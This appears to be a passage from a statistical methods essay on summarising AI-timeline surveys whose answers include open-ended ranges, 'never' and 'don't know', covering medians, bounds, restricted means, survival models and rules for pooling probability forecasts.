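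With midpoints of 5, 18 and 38 years, the 23 people who chose a range with two ends have a mean of 26.8 years. Midpoints are accurate if answers are spread evenly within each range, which is doubtful because many people think in round numbers. But wherever those 23 people's true answers fall within their ranges, the mean for all 73 who did not say "never" would shift by at most three years in either direction.

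The error for "more than 50 years" has no such limit. Fifty of the 73 people chose it, so *q* is 68%. A code of 50 gives a mean of 42.7 years, a code of 100 gives 76.9, and a code of 200 gives 145.4. Nothing in the answers favours one code over another. If the analyst gives "never" the same code, *q* rises to 81%.

The analyst can report a lower limit without making any assumption about the late answers. If everyone who chose a range is placed at its lower end, the mean is 39.7 years, so the average wait expected by those 73 people is at least about 40 years.

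An answer that gives only an upper limit causes less trouble, because a wait can't be shorter than zero. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues changed "<20" to 20, which can be off by at most 20 years.

The analyst may not be able to work out *q* from an old poll. Müller and Bostrom reproduce five shares from Donald Michie's 1972 poll, including 25% for "more than 50 years", but the shares add up to 62%. *q* for the open-ended range is 25% if the remaining 38% of people count towards the total, and 40% if they do not.

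Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. For superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts in many fields, 12.7% chose the open-ended range "more than 25 years". Counting those answers as 100 years instead of 30 would raise the mean by about nine years.

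The same poll shows the effect of coding "already" as 0, which turns the formula into *M* = (1 − *q*)*m*. Of the researchers polled, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists. Including them makes the mean 22.3% lower than the mean of everyone else's answers, whatever those answers are. Coding "already" as 0 can't lower the mean below 0, whereas a larger code for "never" always raises it further.

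### Fitting a curve to the late answers

An analyst can fit a curve to the answers and use it to estimate how late the open-ended ones are on average, instead of choosing a number for them by hand. The result then depends on which curve the analyst chooses.

The simplest curve is exponential, which assumes that the same proportion of the remaining answers falls in each further year. In the ten-person poll, eight people gave a number or said "10 or more". The standard estimate of the curve's mean for these eight is the sum of their answers, with "10 or more" counted as 10, divided by the number of plain numbers, or 48 / 6 = 8 years. Under this curve, answers above 10 lie another 8 years beyond it on average, so the fit has the same effect as coding "10 or more" as 18.

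A Pareto curve, which economists often use for the highest incomes, allows for much later answers. Under this curve, a fixed share of the answers remains each time the number of years doubles. Suppose a quarter of the answers above 10 years are also above 20, a quarter of those are above 40, and so on. The answers above 10 then average 20 years, and the mean for the eight people is 8.5 years. If 40% remain at each doubling, the answers above 10 average 41 years and the mean for the eight people is 13.8. If half or more remain, both averages are infinite.

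Two answers of "10 or more" can't show which of these shares is right. The AI@50 counts contain slightly more information, but a Pareto curve that matches them has no finite mean. Of the 64 people who expected to wait more than 25 years but did not say "never", 50 (78%) expected to wait more than 50 years.

A fitted curve still has one advantage over an arbitrary code, which is that the analyst has to state an assumption that others can criticise. It works best when few answers are open-ended and the plain numbers extend close to the limit. In the AI@50 poll, more than two-thirds of the answers to be fitted lie beyond the last known point.

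### When a mean is defensible

People usually argue for the mean because, unlike the median, it depends on how late the late answers are. For an organisation that pays a cost every year until the event happens, the difference between 60 years and 600 matters, and the average wait is the right quantity to multiply by the yearly cost. But if even one respondent literally means "never", the average wait is infinite, so the organisation needs to limit its planning period.

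With such a limit, the mean no longer depends on an invented number. Suppose a ministry has a ten-year budget and wants to know how many of those years respondents expect to pass before the event. Anyone who answers "10 or more" or "never" expects all ten to pass, so 10 is the correct code for both. If the "don't know" is left out, the mean of the ten-person poll is 58 / 9, or 6.4 years. The ministry can use this figure as long as it describes it as the expected wait within the next ten years, not as a forecast that the event will happen in 6.4 years.

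A mean without a limit is defensible if no reasonable code would change it much. To check this, the analyst multiplies *q* by the difference between the earliest and latest codes that a critic might propose. In the 2012–13 poll, changing the code from 2500 to 3000 moves the mean year for a 10% chance by six years, because only two people said "never". For a 90% chance, the same change moves the mean by 82 years.

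Means of probabilities are safer than means of years because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, and 0% accurately represents "never". In the fixed-years framing of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski reports mean probabilities of 18%, 35% and 55% that machines can do all tasks within 10, 20 and 40 years, against medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. For all occupations the gap is larger, with a mean of 25% and a median of 10% for the next 50 years, but one person who types an absurd number can't create a gap of that size, which requires many respondents who give high probabilities.

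## Summaries that need no invented number

To find a median, an analyst needs only the order of the answers. Without the "don't know", the answers in the ten-person poll are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, "10 or more", "10 or more" and "never". Their median is 6 years, whatever values of 10 or more the analyst assigns to the last three.

Answers at the early end need no invented number either. In a March 2023 poll of 2,003 UK adults, 21% thought that human-level AI already existed (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*). To find the median, it is enough to put those answers first in the order. The median answer was the range 2030–2039, and the order of the answers can't narrow it to a year.

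With an even number of answers, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle ones, which requires both to be numbers. If they are 8 and "10 or more", they have no midpoint. *Nonparametric Bounds on the Income Distribution in the Presence of Item Nonresponse* (Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest, 1999) defines the median as the smallest value with at least half of the answers at or below it. This avoids the problem because the median is always an answer that somebody gave. With an even number of answers, it is the earlier of the two middle ones, so the median can be slightly early.

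Other quantiles work the same way. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) lists quartiles for the 2011 conference poll in which people could answer "never". For a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, the quartiles were 2040, 2050 and 2080. If these quartiles include the "never" answers, at most a quarter of the participants said "never", since the third quartile is a year.

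### Where the median falls short

Once more than half of the answers are "never", the median is "never" too. An analyst who wants a date may then report the median of the remaining answers without saying so. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* (2017) covers 140 responses to questions about when AI would reach various milestones. One question asked when AI would have raised the median income of US workers by 15%, and 71 people chose "Later/Never". Even if nobody skipped the question, that is more than half, so the median answer is "Later/Never". The published median is 2030, which can only be the median for the minority who gave a date.

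AI Impacts lists the median of the 2006 AI@50 poll as later than 2056. Of the 123 participants, 50 chose "never". If twelve more had done so, the median would have been "never", and there would have been no date to report.

The median also does not depend on how late the latest answers are. If the last three people in the ten-person poll had each answered 9 years, the median would still be 6. Someone who has to prepare for a long wait needs to know the difference, and a higher quantile shows part of it. The 75th percentile of the nine answers is "10 or more", but in the altered poll it is 9 years.

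A third weakness appears when people choose from a list. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of three polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, offered 21 positions. The first five were the single years from 2026 to 2030. Later dates were spaced further apart, ending with 2200 and 2300, and were followed by "later" and "never". The list suits a median because it separates very late dates from "never" and needs no number for either.

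The median for the "singularity", which the organiser defined loosely as a point of explosive growth or one beyond which nobody can predict, was 2038.5. Voters could not choose that date, but it is the midpoint between the two nearest positions, 2037 and 2040. Half of the voters chose 2037 or earlier and half chose 2040 or later. One more vote would have moved the median to 2037 or 2040, so a change of a year or two between polls like this one may reflect a single voter.

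For AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts, the median was 2035, but the organiser estimated that a continuous scale would have given about 2034. Analysts usually make such an estimate by spreading each option's voters evenly over the years closest to that option. For 2035, those years run from 2033.5 to 2036, the midpoints between 2035 and the neighbouring options, 2032 and 2037. Suppose that 100 people vote, 46 of them choose 2032 or earlier and 20 choose 2035. Reaching 50 takes four of those 20 people, or a fifth, and a fifth of the way from 2033.5 to 2036 is 2034. Assuming even spacing is harmless here because the answer can't be off by more than a year or two, but between 2200 and 2300 it could be off by decades.

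The organiser also asked when the world would "get crazy", for example through unemployment above 20% in most countries. The median answer was also 2035, about one year after the adjusted date of 2034 for expert-level AI. When the organiser matched each person's two answers, however, the gap was about three years. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and only the median difference describes how long people expect to wait between the two events.

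Voters were to give the median year of their own distribution, with "an even chance of happening before or after", but the instructions didn't say whether to include the chance that the singularity never happens. This affects every answer. Someone who puts that chance at 60% could answer "never", since their probability that it has happened never reaches 50%. They could also assume that it does happen and give the year that splits the remaining 40% in half. Both readings are reasonable, but they can put the same person at opposite ends of the list.

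The list had no "don't know" option. One commenter wrote that they were confident human-level AI would not arrive by 2035 but had no idea how to choose a median year. They drew two random numbers of years, which gave 2158 and 2083, and could not say which was the better guess. They would probably have chosen "don't know" if they could, but that would have left out their confidence about 2035. An answer of "after 2035" would have included it and been enough to place them above the median.

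### Bounds for the missing answers

Wherever the "don't know" in the ten-person poll falls in the order, the median must be between 5.5 years (if it comes first) and 7 years (if it comes last).

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach into a general method and named the limits worst-case bounds. The analyst first bounds the share of people who expect the event by a given date. Let *p* be the share of people who answered and *F* the share of those answers at or before the date. The share among everyone is at least *pF*, if all the missing answers are later, and at most *pF* + (1 − *p*), if none are. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − *p*, the share of missing answers. In the ten-person poll, five of the nine answers are 6 years or less, so between 50% and 60% of people expect the event within six years.

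Vazquez-Alvarez and colleagues invert the formula to get from these shares to the median. The lower bound for the median is the quantile of the given answers at 1 − 0.5/*p*, and the upper bound is the quantile at 0.5/*p*. With *p* = 0.9, these are the quantiles at 44% and 56%. Under their definition of a quantile, the bounds for the ten-person poll are 5 and 6 years, whereas the midpoint rule gives 5.5 and 7. The two pairs differ only because the poll has few answers, and the difference would shrink in a larger poll.

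When many answers are missing, the bounds become very wide. When the Sentience Institute asked whether sentient AI is possible, 40% of respondents said "don't know". If the same share of a sample says "don't know" to a timeline question, the median can lie anywhere between the 17% and 83% quantiles of the remaining answers. The 75% quantile has no upper bound, because the missing 40% could all be later than any date. If half or more of the answers are missing, the median is practically unbounded too.

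The standard objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide, and many analysts prefer to assume that the missing answers resemble the others. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, reply that the available data cannot be used to test this assumption. In their example from a US survey of young people, 78% of those whose 1991 employment status was recorded had a job, but the status of 18.4% of the original sample was missing. The true share with a job could therefore be anything from 64% to 82%. Sampling error adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty to each limit, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed the range.

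Horowitz and Manski trace the idea to a 1954 study of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, and note that later work on surveys did not take it up. Official statistics still mostly omit it. A column on VoxEU explains that the US Census Bureau fills most gaps in its household survey by copying a similar household's answer, without knowing how close the copy is to the truth. Manski (2016) instead calculated intervals for median household income, the family poverty rate and the unemployment rate. These intervals hold whatever the missing answers were.

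An analyst can narrow the bounds with an assumption that critics may find easier to accept than full similarity between people who answer and people who don't. Vazquez-Alvarez and colleagues studied 2,207 Dutch adults, 8% of whom did not state their income, and considered the assumption that people with high incomes are more likely to keep them private. Under that assumption, the median of the stated incomes is the lower bound. In a timeline poll, the equivalent assumption would be that people who say "don't know" tend, if anything, to have later dates in mind. This raises the lower bound in the ten-person poll from 5.5 to 6 years and leaves the upper bound at 7.

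A follow-up question can do the same without any assumption. *Bounds on Quantiles in the Presence of Full and Partial Item Nonresponse* extends Manski's method to surveys in which people who refuse to give a figure may still choose a range. The pollster in the invented poll could ask the undecided person whether they lean towards less or more than six years. An answer of "less" would put the median between 5.5 and 6, and "more" between 6 and 7.

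Horowitz and Manski's formula for bounding the ordinary mean uses the lowest and highest values that a missing answer could have. A number of years has no highest value, so the formula gives no finite upper bound unless a limit comes from somewhere else.

### Means that limit the late answers

A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of answers at each end and averages the rest. It can be calculated without inventing a number only if the trimming removes every answer without an exact number. Trimming one of the nine answers from each end removes 2 and "never" but keeps both answers of "10 or more". Trimming three from each end leaves 5, 6 and 8, which have a mean of 6.3 years. Trimming four from each end leaves only the median.

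To get a trimmed mean, the analyst must also discard three clear early answers. Cutting only the late answers would give 4.7 years, the mean of the six plain numbers, which is biased because it leaves out the sceptics. In the 2012–13 expert poll, 28 of 170 people said they would never be 90% confident, so an analyst would have to discard 28 answers from each end, about a third of the total, to get a trimmed mean for that question.

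A winsorized mean, named after the statistician Charles Winsor, counts every respondent. The analyst replaces the three lowest answers with the lowest one that remains, and the three highest with the highest that remains. The nine answers become 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 8 and 8, and their mean is 58 / 9, or 6.4 years. The replacement values come from the answers themselves, whereas a cap is chosen by the analyst. But 8 years now stands for "never", so the result describes the middle of the group rather than an average wait.

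The restricted mean has a clearer meaning. It is the average number of years that pass before the event within a fixed horizon, like the 6.4 years found earlier for the ministry with a ten-year budget. It equals the winsorized mean in this poll only by coincidence. The analyst can compute it from the share of people still waiting in each year. All nine people wait through the first two years, eight through the third, seven through the fourth, six through the fifth, five through the sixth, four through the seventh and eighth, and three through the last two. The total is 18 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 8 + 6 = 58 person-years, or 6.4 years each.

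Subtracting the restricted mean from ten leaves 3.6 years, the average time left in the horizon after the event. A ministry that pays for a programme only after the event could budget with that figure. The restricted mean also rises when doubt grows, as it should. If the person who said 8 switches to "never", it rises by two-ninths of a year. Its worst-case bounds are finite too, because the undecided person's answer must count as between 0 and 10 years. Including that person puts the restricted mean between 5.8 and 6.8 years.

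The weakness of this summary is that it depends on the choice of horizon. The longest horizon this poll allows is ten years, because we don't know how the answers of "10 or more" are spread beyond that. Two polls can be compared only at the same horizon, and an analyst who can choose the horizon after seeing the answers can partly shape the result.

The harmonic mean handles "never" without a horizon. The analyst turns each wait into a rate, so that 2 years becomes half an event per year and 8 years becomes an eighth, then averages the rates and turns the average back into years. "Never" has a rate of zero. The rate for "10 or more" is between zero and a tenth, so the result has a lower and an upper limit. The rates for the six plain numbers add up to 1.575. If both "10 or more" answers mean 10 years, the harmonic mean of the nine answers is 9 / 1.775, or 5.1 years. If they mean "never",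 it is 9 / 1.575, or 5.7 years.

The harmonic mean favours early dates, which is a drawback despite its narrow range. If "10 or more" is counted as 10 years, changing the earliest answer from 2 years to 1 lowers the result by 1.1 years, while changing 8 years to 80 raises it by only about 0.3. A single answer of "already", entered as 0 years, has an infinite rate and makes the harmonic mean zero. About one in five people gave that answer in the 2023 UK poll. The harmonic mean suits quantities such as speeds, where the rate matters, but there is little reason to use it for a timeline poll.

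### Survival methods

Medical researchers have long worked with the same kind of data. At the end of a study, some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that these patients' survival time is longer than the study. The Kaplan–Meier estimate includes these patients for as long as researchers observed them. For each time a patient dies, the analyst divides the number who survive that moment by the number still under observation just before it, then multiplies these fractions together.

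In the ten-person poll, multiplying the fractions gives the same result as counting the people still waiting, because every open-ended answer starts at 10, later than all the plain numbers. The method makes a difference only when an open-ended answer starts earlier than some of the plain numbers, as it would if the person who said 3 years had said "more than 3".

| Year named | Waiting just before | Share waiting just after |
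|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 4 | 7 | 89% × 6/7 = 76% |
| 5 | 6 | 76% × 5/6 = 63% |
| 6 | 5 | 63% × 4/5 = 51% |
| 8 | 4 | 51% × 3/4 = 38% |

The share waiting first drops below half at 8 years, so the estimated median is 8. In effect, the method divides the weight of the one person who said "more than 3" equally among the seven people with later answers. This is an assumption about what that person meant, and without it the median could be anywhere from 6 to 8 years, depending on where their answer belongs.

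The assumption is most plausible when the pollster set the cut-off. If an analyst combines a poll whose list ends at "10 or more" with another that ends at "50 or more", the people in the first poll who expect a long wait may well resemble those in the second. The assumption is weaker when respondents choose the cut-off themselves, because somebody who volunteers "at least 3 years" may be thinking of a date not far beyond 3 years.

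For answers that are ranges, statisticians use an extension named after Bruce Turnbull. If everyone chooses from the same list of non-overlapping ranges, it also reduces to counting, and the estimate for each range is the share of people who chose it. It becomes useful when ranges overlap. Suppose six people say "within 10 years", two say "10 to 20 years" and two say only "within 20 years". The analyst first splits the last two people evenly between the two decades, which puts 70% of the group in the first decade. Splitting them again 70/30 gives 74%. Repeating this with each new percentage gives 74.8% and eventually settles at 75%, which is the first decade's share among the eight people who gave narrower answers.

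Turnbull's method does not show where within a decade the answers lie. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) reviews ways to compute medians, means and other statistics from ranges while keeping that uncertainty visible. The true median, for example, must lie between the median of the ranges' lower ends and the median of their upper ends.

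The Kaplan–Meier and Turnbull estimates do not separate people who expect a very long wait from people who expect the event never to happen. Cure models, named for patients whose disease never returns, attempt this by dividing the group into a share *c* for whom the event never happens and a share 1 − *c* whose waiting times follow some curve. If *S*(*t*) is the share of the second subgroup still waiting after *t* years, then the share of the whole group still waiting is *c* + (1 − *c*)*S*(*t*). The analyst estimates *c* from the level at which the observed curve flattens.

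In the ten-person poll, the estimate of *c* depends almost entirely on the curve the analyst assumes. Suppose the poll had not offered "never", so three of the nine people said "10 or more". With an exponential curve, the best fit puts *c* at zero, because the curve already places enough answers beyond ten years. If the analyst instead assumes that everyone who expects the event expects it within ten years, *c* is three out of nine. The answers fit either assumption. Because the actual poll offered "never", the pollster could count the people who chose it, one in nine.

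Cure models work well in medicine when researchers follow patients until long after most relapses occur. A timeline poll whose list of answers ends at 10 or 50 years has no such follow-up period. The method is therefore a last resort for old polls that lacked a "never" option, and the analyst should show the estimate under several curves.

### The share who say "never", and a date for the rest

If the poll offered "never" as an answer, the analyst can publish the share of people who chose it separately from the median of the dated answers. In the ten-person poll, one of the nine people with a view said "never", and the median of the other eight answers is 5.5 years. If the analyst also publishes the quantiles of the dated answers, a reader can calculate the median of all the answers. With a share *q* of "never" answers, that median is the quantile of the dated answers at 0.5 / (1 − *q*).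 Here that is the quantile at 56%, which is 6 years.

The MIT survey shows how much the first part can add. Five of its milestones have almost the same published median, but the number of people who chose "Later/Never" varies widely. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that all 140 people answered each question and that the published medians exclude "Later/Never" answers.

| Milestone | Published median | "Later/Never" | Quantile of dated answers that equals the overall median |
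|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars cover half of highway miles | 2030 | 5 | 52% |
| Computers enable half of teaching and learning | 2029 | 11 | 54% |
| A treaty limits AI in cyberwarfare | 2029 | 37 | 68% |
| Computers use most of US energy | 2030 | 40 | 70% |
| AI raises median US income by 15% | 2030 | 71 | none |

A reader who saw only the medians would think the respondents expected all five at about the same time. For computers' energy use, the dated answers had a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 8 years. If they roughly followed a bell curve, the 70% quantile is about 2034, so counting the sceptics moves the median about four years later. For self-driving cars, counting them moves the median later by only months.

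A conditional median published alone can show the same false trend over time as a mean that leaves out "never". If the person who said 8 years in the ten-person poll switches to "never", the conditional median falls from 5.5 years to 5.

### Probabilities in place of shares

The first part of the summary can also be a probability that each respondent gives. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for one in a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

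The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists was 80%, and their median year, if that happens, was 2050. The medians for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, were 80% and 2047. Someone who holds both of the experts' median beliefs gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. For the same person, the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become overall chances of 20% and 60%. Their overall chance passes 50% when the conditional chance passes 62.5%, between 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, that happens in about 2057.

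The missing 20% covers AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that most panelists refuse to recognise, as well as "never". An earlier LEAP question led to confusion between a forecast about the panel and a forecast about the world. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would judge AI progress "rapid" in 2030, but the write-up presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30% of panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, whatever they thought of the progress itself. The LEAP team corrected the wording. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that most panelists will judge that AGI has arrived.

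The figure of 40% by 2050 holds for one imagined person but may not hold for the typical expert, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 20%. If the first and third panelists swapped their answers in the middle column, the medians of the first two columns would stay the same, but the overall chances would become 50%, 72% and 4%, with a median of 50%. Multiplying the medians gives the right result if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that those who think the event most likely also expect it soonest. That pattern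 is plausible for AGI, but we can't confirm it from the two published medians.

The remedy is for an analyst with the individual answers to multiply first, getting each panelist's probability by 2050, and then take the median. Repeating this for other years gives a median probability for each year, but it requires every panelist's full probability curve, not just a single expected date.

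## Combining whole probability distributions

An analyst who has a full curve for every respondent can average them in two ways. The first is to pick a year, read each person's probability for that year off their curve, and average the probabilities. Adamczewski calls this vertical aggregation, because the values lie above one another on a chart with years along the bottom. The second, which he calls horizontal aggregation, is to pick a probability, find the year in which each person's curve reaches it, and average the years.

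An analyst can draw a single date as a curve that jumps from 0% to 100% in the year named. Leaving out the "don't know" answer, the ten-person poll gives nine curves. At six years, five of the nine have jumped, so vertical averaging gives 5/9, or 56%, which is the share of people who expect the event by then. The combined curve can't rise above 8/9, because the curve for the person who said "never" stays at 0%. Horizontal averaging gives the mean of the nine answers at every probability, which is infinite if the analyst takes "never" literally.

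### Four pooling rules

Let *Fᵢ*(*t*) be the probability person *i* gives to the event happening by year *t*, and let *wᵢ* be that person's weight. The weights add up to 1, so if all *n* people count equally, each weight is 1/*n*.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢFᵢ*(*t*)

Quantile averaging works horizontally. If *Tᵢ*(*p*) is the year in which person *i*'s curve reaches probability *p*, the combined curve reaches *p* in the year

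*T*(*p*) = Σ *wᵢTᵢ*(*p*)

The pointwise median takes the middle probability for each year:

*F*(*t*) = median of *F*₁(*t*), …, *Fₙ*(*t*)

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 75% becomes 3 to 1. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds together, each raised to the power of that person's weight, and turns the result back into a probability:

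*O*(*t*) = Π [*Fᵢ*(*t*) / (1 − *Fᵢ*(*t*))]^*wᵢ* and *F*(*t*) = *O*(*t*) / (1 + *O*(*t*))

Taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. It reacts much more strongly to very small and very large probabilities than the linear pool does. In Adamczewski's example, one person gives 10% and another gives 1%. If the second person changes to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person had good reason to go from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but if they were merely overconfident, it lets one careless answer distort the combined forecast.

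The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after everybody learns the same news. Suppose one person gives 50% and another 10%, and a discovery then triples both people's odds, raising their forecasts to 75% and 25%. The geometric mean of odds rises from 25% to 50%, so the group's odds triple too. The linear pool rises from 30% to 50%, but tripling the odds of 30% would give 56%, so its result depends on when the analyst pools the forecasts.

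Adamczewski found that taking the median probability for each year gave the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. He suspected a theorem but had not written down a proof. For an odd number of people, the proof is short. The median probability for 2050 is at least 40% exactly when more than half of the people give at least 40% for 2050. Those people's curves reach 40% by 2050, so more than half of the 40% dates are 2050 or earlier, and therefore the median 40% date is too. The same steps work in reverse, and for any year and any probability, because the curves never fall.

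The vertical and horizontal medians can differ when the number of people is even and the analyst uses the midpoint of the two middle values. With two people, for example, the vertical median is the linear pool and the horizontal median is quantile averaging. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle values are usually so close that the difference is negligible.

### One believer and one doubter

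Person A gives the event a 50% chance by 2035 and a 100% chance by 2060. Person B gives it a 10% chance by 2035 and a 40% chance by 2060, and thinks it will never happen if it has not happened by then. To get a full curve for each person, we can assume that both probabilities start at 0% in 2025 and rise in straight lines between these points.

| Rule | By 2035 | By 2060 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
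| Linear pool | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Quantile averaging | 18% | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The linear pool levels off at 70%, the average of 100% and 40%, so it has no date by which the event is 90% likely. Leaving that date blank is correct because the pool gives a 30% chance that the event never happens, which any 90% date would hide. In general, the probability that a linear pool gives to "never" is the average of the probabilities people gave to it.

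Quantile averaging works up to 40%. A reaches 40% in 2033 and B in 2060, so the combined curve reaches it in the middle of 2046. B never reaches 41%, so it has no year to average with A's. If the analyst treats B's missing year as infinitely late, the average is also infinitely late, and the combined curve stays at 40% forever. The same would happen in a group of a thousand people in which 999 shared A's view, whereas the linear pool for that group would level off at 99.94%.

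The geometric mean of odds has the opposite fault. For 2035, it multiplies even odds by odds of 1 to 9 and takes the square root, which gives 1 to 3, or 25%. For 2060, A's odds are infinite, so the group's odds are infinite whatever B answers. If A had answered 99% instead of 100%, the result would have been 89%, and with 99.9% it would have been 96%. People who answer 100% in a survey rarely have an exact figure such as 99% or 99.9% in mind, yet the result depends on which it is. If B had answered 0%, the result would have been undefined, because the rule would multiply infinity by zero.

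Answers of exactly 0% and 100% are common in real surveys. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about the job of retail salesperson, more than a quarter of respondents given the fixed-years framing answered that there was a 100% chance by 2073. Adamczewski therefore could not use the geometric mean of odds on that survey. Even where respondents had avoided the extremes, many of their fitted curves came so close to 0% or 100% that the computer rounded them to exactly those values. This happened more readily near 100%, because computers can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. A forecast very close to 100% could therefore be treated as certain when an equally confident forecast near 0% was not.

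The pointwise median can differ from an average only when there are at least three people. If C gives 20% by 2035 and 90% by 2060, the medians are also 20% and 90%, and A's certainty and B's disbelief cause no difficulty. The drawback is that the median would be the same if B had given 85% for 2060 instead of 40%.

### What is known about calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool, or average, of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is never calibrated, and that the pooled probabilities stay too close to the middle.

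When two experts reach the same conclusion from different evidence, the group should be more confident than either of them. For example, an event has an even chance of happening, and each expert has an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each expert gives a probability of 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and each is calibrated. When both give 80%, the linear pool is also 80%. But both clues point to the event in 64% of the cases in which it happens and only 4% of the cases in which it does not, so the true probability is 64/68, or about 94%.

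Ranjan and Gneiting corrected for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50%, and they estimated the size of the adjustment from past forecasts. AI timelines have hardly any track record from which to estimate it. The right adjustment also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both experts in the example had seen the same clue, 80% would have been correct without any adjustment. AI researchers largely read the same papers, so their pooled forecasts may need less adjustment than those of people with independent evidence.

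In 2013 Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler compared the linear pool with quantile averaging. The two have the same mean, but quantile averaging gives a narrower distribution whenever people disagree. Suppose one person is sure the event will happen in the 2030s and another is sure it will happen in the 2050s, and each spreads their probability evenly over the decade. The linear pool puts half the probability in each of those decades and none in the 2040s, while quantile averaging puts all of it in the 2040s. The standard deviation is about 10 years for the linear pool and 3 years for quantile averaging.

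Which of these is better depends on why the two people differ. If they hold rival theories of how AI will develop, one of them may well be right, and the 2040s are a poor guess because both theories exclude them. If they share a theory but one has overestimated the pace of development and the other has underestimated it, the 2040s are a sensible guess. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging did better on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. But growth and inflation always take some value, so none of those forecasters could answer "never".

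Recent theory also covers surveys that collect only a few points of each person's distribution. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, looked for the best way to combine several experts' medians or intervals into one point forecast of a quantity with a known minimum and maximum. They judged each rule by the most its squared error could exceed that of someone who had all the experts' information.

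With no restriction on what the experts know, no rule beats ignoring them and always forecasting the middle of the range. Song and colleagues prove this with an example in which the outcome depends on whether two hidden coins match, and each of two experts sees one coin. Together the experts know the answer, but each alone can only report even chances. Song and colleagues then exclude such cases by assuming that each further expert adds no more information than the one before. Under that assumption, the best rule for medians gives a weight of 1/*n* to the average median and the remaining weight to the middle of the range.

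For the ten-person poll with a ten-year limit, this rule would start from 5 years, the middle of the range. The nine answers average 6.4 years under that limit, so the forecast moves a ninth of the way from 5 to 6.4 and ends at about 5.2. Few pollsters would accept a rule that uses so little of what people told them, and a worst-case guarantee is not meant to describe the typical poll.

An interval improves on the constant forecast in the worst case only if it covers less than 1/√*n* of each expert's probability, where *n* is the number of experts. For nine experts, that is a third. An interval from the 10% to the 90% point covers 80%, which is too much for any group of two or more. In their fixed-probabilities framing, the AI Impacts surveys ask for exactly those two points, along with the 50% point. The theory doesn't cover a wait with no upper limit, but anyone who wants a single date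 from such a survey would still do well to rely more on the middle answer than on the outer two.

### From three answers to a curve

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey each gave three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a full curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's pairs and combined the curves in a linear pool, which gave the published date of 2047. That year, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks, and 774 answered the one about all occupations.

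Respondents give probabilities under the fixed-years framing and years under the fixed-probabilities framing, so their answers can't be averaged together until full curves are fitted to both. Comparing waves also requires curves, because fixed-years answers from different waves refer to different calendar years.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability density at time *t* is

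*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*)

The denominator is a constant that makes the total probability over all future times equal 1. The cumulative curve adds up this density from now until *t*. It therefore approaches 100% as *t* grows, whatever *k* and *θ* are, so a gamma curve leaves no probability for "never".

Suppose someone gives the event a 12% chance within 10 years, 23% within 20 and 40% within 40, and thinks that it will never happen after that. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* = 78 years passes within half a percentage point of all three answers. But the curve reaches 50% after 54 years and 90% after 180, while this person's probability never exceeds 40%. Another person could give the same three answers but expect the probability to keep rising, and the fitted curve would be identical.

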